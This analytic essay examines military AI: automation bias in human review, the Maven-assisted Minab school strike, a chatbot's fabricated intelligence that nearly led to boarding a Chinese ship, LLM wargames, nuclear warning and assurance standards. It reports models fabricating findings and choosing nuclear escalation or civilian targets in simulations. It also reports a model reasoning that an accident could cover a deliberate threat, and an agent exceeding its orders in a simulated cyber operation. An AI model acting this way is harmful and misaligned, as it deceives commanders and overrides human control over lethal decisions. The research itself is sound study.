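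In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. The instruments were always right, and the aid was right most of the time. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

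Professionals can also act on false automated warnings. In an earlier experiment with 25 airline pilots, Mosier and her colleagues set off a false warning of an engine fire that the other instruments did not support. Nearly all the pilots who received it shut the engine down, although pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough. Some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

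Reading X-rays may be the task closest to studying drone images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
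|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Long | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the advice was good. When it was bad, experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong. The radiologists had to choose among several categories, which is harder than accepting or rejecting a target.

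These results make it possible to estimate roughly what a human check is worth. If reviewers catch a share c of the model's harmful errors, the failure rate p falls to

p × (1 − c).

If the system's error rate, p, is 1%, the rate after review is 0.54% when reviewers catch 46% of the errors and 0.8% when they catch 20%. Both are above the 0.5% break-even rate in the earlier illustration of a building nominated for a strike. We can't assume the radiologists' percentages apply to targeting officers, but any claim that a person makes the system safe depends on c, the share of errors that reviewers catch. A command could measure c by planting known errors among the nominations.

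Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a national-security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the aid was said to be also affected the results.

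The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences, so the experiment doesn't show how trained officers behave in war. But the curve is worrying for a department that has made generative AI available to more than a million people in a year, since many of them will know only a little about it. The curve also suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it raises confidence faster than understanding.

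Adding a second person may not help either. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training about the bias reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong automated prompt, but not errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

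The American military met this problem long before it had machine-learned models. The software in its Patriot air-defence system tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire by itself or recommend that the crew fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado and killed both men aboard after the software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming missile and killed its pilot.

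People were present both times. The British inquiry found that the battery crew that hit the Tornado had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, the battery lacked equipment and communications that would have helped identify the jet, and the Tornado's own identification signal had probably failed. The inquiry also found that if the battery crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A short delay might have saved two lives, but if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the battery crew. The speed of the threat is the best argument for automatic fire in air defence, and it applies much less to fixed targets such as buildings.

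In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and concluded that its operating rules were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the system perhaps millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. A fault that almost never appears in testing can easily occur in a war of that size.

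Because the Patriot followed written rules, engineers could find the faulty criteria and tighten them, which is harder with a learned model. The lessons about human operators apply to learned models much more directly. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) compares the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that the services' different doctrine and training shaped how far crews relied on similar automation. The value of c therefore depends heavily on what a service trains its operators to do, not just on whether an operator is present.

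### Maven and the tempo of the Iran war

The pace of Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, is usually given as 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) credits this figure to The Washington Post, which reported in March that US forces were using Maven to generate and rank targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, instead says that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in that time. People could reject half of the 1,000 targets a program proposes, but every target struck has presumably passed whatever review there was.

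A day has 86,400 seconds. If k reviewers divide n targets among them and each target gets one review, the time available for each is

t = 86,400 × k / n.

| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |

An officer with 17 seconds per target can do little more than confirm that the entry exists. An officer with 86 seconds can read a summary and look at a picture, and one with 29 minutes can also check the date of the building's latest photograph. These times assume that people work around the clock, so twelve-hour shifts would halve them. Requiring two people to review each target would halve them again.

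Armies want AI partly to keep the number of people involved small. Emelia Probasco reported in CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the efficiency of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of 2,000. The corps's goal was to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, 20 people splitting the work would each have 72 seconds per decision, and one person working alone would have 3.6 seconds.

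This arithmetic doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. The published figures don't include the number of reviewers, the time they took or the share of nominations they rejected. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, so the average target may have had hours of attention spread over years, while one that came up that afternoon may have had only seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. His statement could be true whether someone reviewed a target for half an hour or just clicked to approve it.

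Better evidence of time pressure comes from officials who told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, as Hindustan Times reports. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

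Two later changes affect how much a reviewer can check. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. That saves staff from copying information between programs, and it could show targeteers a warning they would otherwise have missed. But an officer who once compared two systems now has only one to consult. The Pentagon was also due to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). What staff learned in the spring about Claude's mistakes is at best a rough guide to the mistakes its replacements will make.

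### The part AI played at Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon investigated, but in October officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is publicly known about AI's role therefore comes from officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg. They said over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

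The error originated in the main targeting database, which still listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The land had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express reports that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

AI is relevant here to whether somebody might have caught the error. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack became known, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a source in Hindustan Times. If staff expected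 warnings that the software had not been built to give, they wrongly took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. This is an error of omission like those that Skitka's students made, except that the students' aid was supposed to give warnings.

Whether AI proposed the school as a target is less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that Bloomberg reported a recommendation by Maven. The New Indian Express says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself, and Livingstone cites former officials who blame people, not AI. These accounts can all be true, since software that ranks military sites would rank a school listed as one in the database, and people would still have approved the target.

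Better object recognition alone would not have corrected the record, because the question was what the building was used for. But satellite images had shown a playground, sports markings and separate entrances for years, and a program that compared old records with recent images might have flagged the discrepancy that the targeteers missed. Minab therefore gives some support to the view that AI can reduce civilian deaths, but not to the idea that a person's approval makes up for whatever the software leaves unchecked.

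### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN first reported the incident in September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how a report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme caused alarm across the military.

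The incident began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had provided on the ship's manifest. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a former senior official told CNN that internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

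The chatbot wrongly concluded from a mix of public information and classified signals intelligence that the cargo was nuclear weapons components. Most outlets report that the chatbot combined the material, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave it the mixture. The difference matters for preventing a repeat because models fabricate less often when they work from documents they have been given. If the analyst supplied everything, the case suggests that source documents protect against fabrication less than they seem to.

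The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional product. The reformatting added no evidence, but it removed signs that could have helped readers judge the original finding. An officer who would doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen may trust the same sentence in a standard report as the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources.

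Commanders treated the report as accurate. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and by then aircraft were in the air.

Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind it. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. The ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

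Several people had failed to catch the error by then. The analyst was the human in the loop and passed on a false finding, perhaps without suspecting it was false. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has said whether the analyst knew of the error, or what checks the report went through before it reached the boarding party. Everyone who then acted on the report could have been a further safeguard. But they all had the same document, and people who have read only a conclusion add no evidence for it by agreeing. Some intelligence officials told CNN that adopting AI puts analysts under pressure to produce faster, The Indian Express reports. The military also has no single standard for verifying what AI tools generate, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

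The check that worked was also human, as officials went back to the intelligence itself and stopped the operation. They had time to do so because intercepting a ship takes a while and commanders can recall a boarding party until it is on deck. A targeting officer with 86 seconds could not have done the same. The published accounts don't explain why the officials looked. They may have been following a rule, in which case the system worked, though very late. But if they looked only because somebody had a bad feeling, the next such report might get through.

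CNN's story relies on unnamed sources, and the many outlets that repeated it in September did not confirm it independently. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying, so readers have to take the sources' word that the report was "entirely false". The basic account is plausible because four people described the episode and language models are known to make this kind of mistake.

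One caught error is weak evidence of how many errors people miss. A source told CNN that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community since the tools spread, but these too are only the cases somebody noticed.

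## Crisis escalation and nuclear command

Commanders could call off the boarding of the Chinese ship because ships are slow enough that somebody had time to check the intelligence. Missiles and drones leave much less time, and the other side may be relying on automated systems too. Under those conditions, a small war can widen even if every system on both sides mostly works.

### How working systems can widen a war

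Suppose two navies, Blue and Red, face each other in a disputed strait. If Blue can find and strike a target in ten minutes, Red has at most ten minutes to decide whether to move, hide or fire first. Red's commander therefore has a good reason to leave the first response to software, and doing so gives Blue less time too.

When both sides automate their responses, the two systems react to each other. Suppose Blue responds to each provocation with a times its force, and Red with b times. Each full round then multiplies the violence by a × b. If each program responds with 20% more force, which many officers would consider moderate, a × b is 1.44, and the violence grows about sixfold in five rounds. If a × b is below 1, the exchange dies out. Human staffs who take a day over each round give diplomats five days to step in, while software could finish all five rounds in minutes. Testers who examined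 either program alone would find nothing wrong, and neither side can test its program against the enemy's before the war.

False warnings and doubts about intent add to the danger, as in this exchange:

1. A Blue surveillance drone loses its radio link. It follows its instructions and flies home by the shortest route, which passes close to a Red destroyer.
2. The destroyer's software identifies 98% of drones correctly but mistakes this one for an attack drone. The crew have 20 seconds to decide, and they let the ship shoot it down.
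3. Blue's software registers a missile launch and a missing drone. It has no record of the drone's detour because the link was down, so it rates the launch as an unprovoked attack. It recommends scattering Blue's mobile missile launchers along the coast, a standard precaution, and an officer approves within two minutes.
4. Red's warning software learned from exercises in which launchers scattered before an attack. It raises its estimate of a Blue strike from 5% to 60% and recommends destroying the launchers before they disappear.
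5. Red's commander has about ten minutes. She knows that her ship fired in self-defence, but not that the drone was lost. Blue's commander knows that his launchers are moving as a precaution, but not that Red's crew thought they were under attack.

The only clear mistake is the destroyer's software misidentifying one drone. A call between the commanders could still stop the exchange, but only if Blue has worked out what its drone did and Red believes the explanation. Red might not, because a deliberate attacker would also blame its software. If Blue was using an agent that can exceed its orders, as GPT-6 Astra did in Britain's simulated cyber operations, Blue itself may not know whether anyone intended the act.

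### Crises played out by language models

Researchers cannot stage a real crisis as an experiment, so they have had language models play national leaders in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, a single model ran eight imaginary nations, which interacted for 14 turns. A nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each combination of model and scenario (a neutral start, an invasion or a cyberattack), for a total of 150.

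"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action the models took, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. No model de-escalated significantly in any scenario, and in some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in only 0.2% of its actions in the neutral scenario, but each run contained hundreds of actions, so it averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per run. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, chose them about 7% of the time. All of these models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

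Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a game closer to a Cold War crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources and fear of a first strike. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a ladder of 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

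At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Counting both sides of its game against itself, each model played 14 times:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

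Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear actions.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one game out of six and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used the weapons in every game and won 75% of its games against the other models. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have made it look like a very restrained adviser.

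Payne's game also included accidents like the one in the strait. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action learned that the escalation was unintended. This rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although Payne writes in some footnotes that the model chose them. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Claude once reasoned that its opponent did not know an escalation had been accidental, and that this could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. It would be hard to believe an opponent that reasons this way, even if it truthfully said an escalation was accidental.

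*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the simulation by Rivera and colleagues to study the choice of targets instead of nuclear use. Six nations fought an air conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, with 30 runs for each of three models. Llama 3.1 chose at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. These rates varied little by region. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target (one with both civilian and military uses, such as a railway station) rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

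Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. But the list also provides a baseline, because six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and random choices would include about 42 strikes on civilian targets. Llama 3.1, the worst of the three models, averaged 3.5. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, but that is not good enough for a targeting staff, which should never propose bombing a refugee camp.

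### What the simulations can support

Critics can reasonably say that the models were acting out a story. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented a nuclear decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A model that launches in a game might therefore refuse in a real command post. However, the Pentagon is trying to buy models that don't refuse lawful requests, so it can't rely on refusals as protection. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, though a model might have guessed it was in one because the nations were named after colours.

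The rules and prompts also encourage models to escalate. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to how much further it goes. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and made a nuclear launch a guaranteed victory with no possible retaliation. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, which may reflect the instructions as much as the models. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear war in practice.

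The lack of real stakes is a weaker objection to these experiments than the age of the models. People who play wargames don't risk anything either, yet Rivera and colleagues note that human players in similar games tend to be more cautious. None of the experiments tested the models that OpenAI and others released in autumn 2026, and because each used a different game, their results can't show whether newer models are more or less aggressive.

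The simulations show that models' advice can depend on things that should not affect it, such as the language they work in. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

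The largest test supports the same conclusion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. Changing the country being advised and adding sentences about the danger turned these into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the 76 escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

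All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the variation may come from position in the list affecting the models' choices. That would still be a problem for a commander, who needs advice that does not depend on which option comes first. An officer who asks once and gets a clear answer cannot know that the same question might have produced a different answer a minute later. And if the Pentagon replaces its models every few months, their tendencies in a crisis will change as often.

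### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear command is the hardest case because a single error could kill millions of people and nobody could correct it afterwards. Few people propose letting AI decide to launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision. The practical question is how much AI may do before the decision. It could sort satellite and radar data, estimate whether an attack is under way, predict where missiles will land, or draft options for the president. Leaving an option out can influence the decision even when the president makes the final choice.

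US policy is firmest about the last step, carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that this step requires positive human action, but it did not ban any particular system. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. But the human in the loop can still have only a program's estimate to rely on.

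In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation on AI followed until the two countries' leaders held talks in May 2026. The 2024 agreement does not cover warning or advice, so both countries could automate everything up to the decision without breaking it.

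The best-known false alarm shows why the earlier steps matter. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But the alarm came weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, when his superiors had more reason than usual to believe that an attack was coming.

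The effect of such tension is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance of an attack on a given day and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the system never misses a real attack, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

q / (q + f × (1 − q)).

With illustrative numbers:

| Chance of attack that day | One false alarm in 10,000 days | One false alarm in 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|
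| Peace: 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% |
| Severe crisis: 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

Officers should assume in peacetime that an alarm is false, but in a severe crisis they would have good reason to believe the same alarm. An automated exchange like the one in the strait can make both sides think they are in such a crisis even though neither intends to attack. Officers would then be most likely to believe a false alarm.

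Supporters of AI in nuclear warning argue that this is why better software would make the world safer. A program that could tell sunlight from a rocket's exhaust would have prevented the false alarm of 1983. In the table, the better system produces a tenth as many false alarms, so one is much less likely to coincide with a crisis. Software also doesn't get tired, and it could compare more sources in ten minutes than a duty officer can. They are right that fewer presidents will receive a false warning if the improvement is real.

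The improvement would be hard to verify. One false alarm in 100,000 days is one in 274 years, so nobody can confirm the rate by waiting. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to train the program largely on simulations, and a real crisis would differ from its training data. Petrov could doubt the satellites' report of five missiles because he understood what an attack was for, but a program trained on simulated launches might have no basis for doubting the same report if the data looked perfect.

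Merging the sources can also remove a safeguard. Suppose satellites and radar each give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on the same day once in 100 million days. If a single learned program interprets both feeds and has a fault that produces a false alarm from both once in 20,000 days, false alarms that seem to have two independent sources become 5,000 times more common.

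Better surveillance can also make an opponent more nervous. If AI helped the United States find China's mobile missiles, Chinese commanders might fear losing them in a first strike and prepare to launch sooner. The safest role for AI in nuclear warning is probably as an extra check that looks for reasons an alarm might be false, kept separate from the sensors and the officers who read them. It could mistake a real attack for a false alarm, but a country with missile submarines at sea can tolerate that risk better than others because it could retaliate after being hit.

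### Agreements between states

If each side hurries because it expects the other to, an agreement could let both slow down. Governments have tried several forums, and so far none has produced a binding limit on military AI:

| Forum | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | Nearly 60 states, including the United States but not China or Russia | A political promise |
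| Third REAIM summit (2026) | 35 of the 85 states present endorsed its declaration; the United States and China did not | A political promise |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States, China and Russia | A protocol would bind the states that ratified it |
| US-China dialogue (2026) | The two governments | A political agreement with most terms still open |

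The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise to test their systems, to have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments are close to the assurance-first position, although the declaration does not specify how much evidence of reliability is required. An early version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed that November did not.

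The first summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, ended with a call to action that both the United States and China supported. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control over nuclear decisions, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States did not endorse the text either. Support has shrunk as the texts have become more specific, and it no longer includes the two countries with the most advanced military AI.

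The UN talks could in principle produce law. A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017, and many of its members favour banning weapons that nobody can control adequately and regulating the rest. But the group decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. Its mandate covers only autonomous weapons, and therefore excludes decision-support software like Maven and most of the systems in the exchange in the strait.

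American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese officials objected there to American restrictions on China's AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, which relays Chinese radio. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and to set up a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

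On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen later that month, would advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the same HeadTopics article.

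Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect modest results. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might be close to the most the relationship allows.

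An incident channel would address the doubt about intent that made the exchange in the strait so dangerous. But it would have to work within minutes, and most of the examples the experts gave VOA were civilian. A navy might also prefer not to admit that its software confuses surveillance drones with attack drones, since the enemy could exploit the weakness. Using the channel honestly for small incidents would help, because each explanation that proved true would make the next easier to believe.

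Compliance is hard to check because AI is software. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program approves a strike, and engineers can change that within hours. Inspectors who could read the code would learn military secrets, and they would not learn much about how a learned model behaves anyway. A promise to report incidents is easier to check, but only in part. If a Chinese agent breaks into an American power company, the Americans will probably find out and will know whether Beijing warned them. They would not find out about a failure that stayed inside a Chinese command post. To make human control easier to check, each side could keep tamper-proof records of who approved what and open them after an incident. These records would show that an officer pressed the button, and perhaps how long he took, but not whether he understood what he was approving.

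## What military assurance standards require

No treaty limits military AI, so each military writes its own rules for what a model must satisfy before troops use it. Engineers and lawyers wrote most of these rules for equipment whose workings someone could inspect. When nobody can inspect a model's workings, an official usually decides whether to accept the risk.

### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882E

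The Department of Defense's general safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, applies to both hardware and software. Its text dates from a 2012 revision that added techniques for software safety. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1, of September 2023, as the current version.

Engineers first list the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an unintended death, injury or loss. They then give each hazard a severity category:

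- Catastrophic: it could kill or permanently disable someone, do significant environmental damage that nobody can reverse, or cost at least $10 million.
- Critical: it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million.
- Marginal: it could make someone miss a day's work or more, or cost at least $100,000.
- Negligible: anything less.

For hardware, engineers combine a hazard's severity with its probability. They can estimate the probability that a valve will stick by testing many copies and counting how many do. The lowest probability level short of eliminating the hazard is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, according to conference slides from NDIA, a defence industry association.

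Software does not wear out like a valve. It fails whenever it meets a situation that its programmers got wrong, so counting failures across identical copies says little. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's view that software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Engineers therefore replace probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hazard. There are five software control categories:

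1. Autonomous: the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can detect an error and intervene in time to prevent an accident.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene. The category also includes displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant: the software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or it supplies information for critical decisions. In both cases several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
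4. Influential: the software supplies safety-related information to an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. No safety impact.

The severity and the control category together give a software criticality index, from 1 for the most critical software to 5 for software with no bearing on safety. The 2012 edition has this matrix:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
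|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then sets the "level of rigor", which is the minimum work that engineers must do on the software:

| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
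| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

For a learned model, the last column matters most. A programme that hasn't finished its tasks may still field the software. According to the NDIA slides on software, engineers assign a risk level to the unfinished work, and an official then decides whether to accept that risk. Under the department's acquisition rules, the service's top acquisition executive decides on high risks, a program executive officer on serious ones, and the program manager on anything lower.

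Suppose a model has an index of 1. Engineers can read the ordinary code that loads the model and feeds it pictures, but the model's behaviour depends on parameters that nobody can read in the same way. A careful engineer would record the code analysis as incomplete and the risk as high, but a less careful one could analyse only the few thousand lines of ordinary code, report the task as done and record no such risk. The detailed guidance on these tasks is unlikely to settle which is right, because it predates today's models. The American handbook on software safety dates from 2010, NATO's equivalent for munitions from 2008, and JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* from 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

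Contracts can also leave out useful work. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, if a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the standard's third and fourth sections are mandatory. The software matrix is in the fourth section, so it still applies, but the systems-of-systems hazard analysis is optional. Engineers use that analysis to look for accidents that arise when systems work properly but combine badly. Such accidents are a large part of the danger with an agent that calls on other programs.

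### Two models in the matrix

A model that fires a ship's defensive gun at incoming missiles could kill people by mistaking an airliner for a missile, so the severity is catastrophic. The model belongs in category 1 if the crew have no time to stop a wrong shot, and in category 2 if they do. At this severity, both categories give an index of 1, so engineers must analyse everything down to the code.

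An error by a model that ranks targets for an officer can also kill people, so the severity is again catastrophic. But the model only supplies information, and nobody fires unless the officer acts. Engineers would naturally put it in category 4, which gives an index of 3. At that index, they have no duty to analyse its design or code, and if they leave work unfinished, the program manager can accept the risk without asking anyone more senior.

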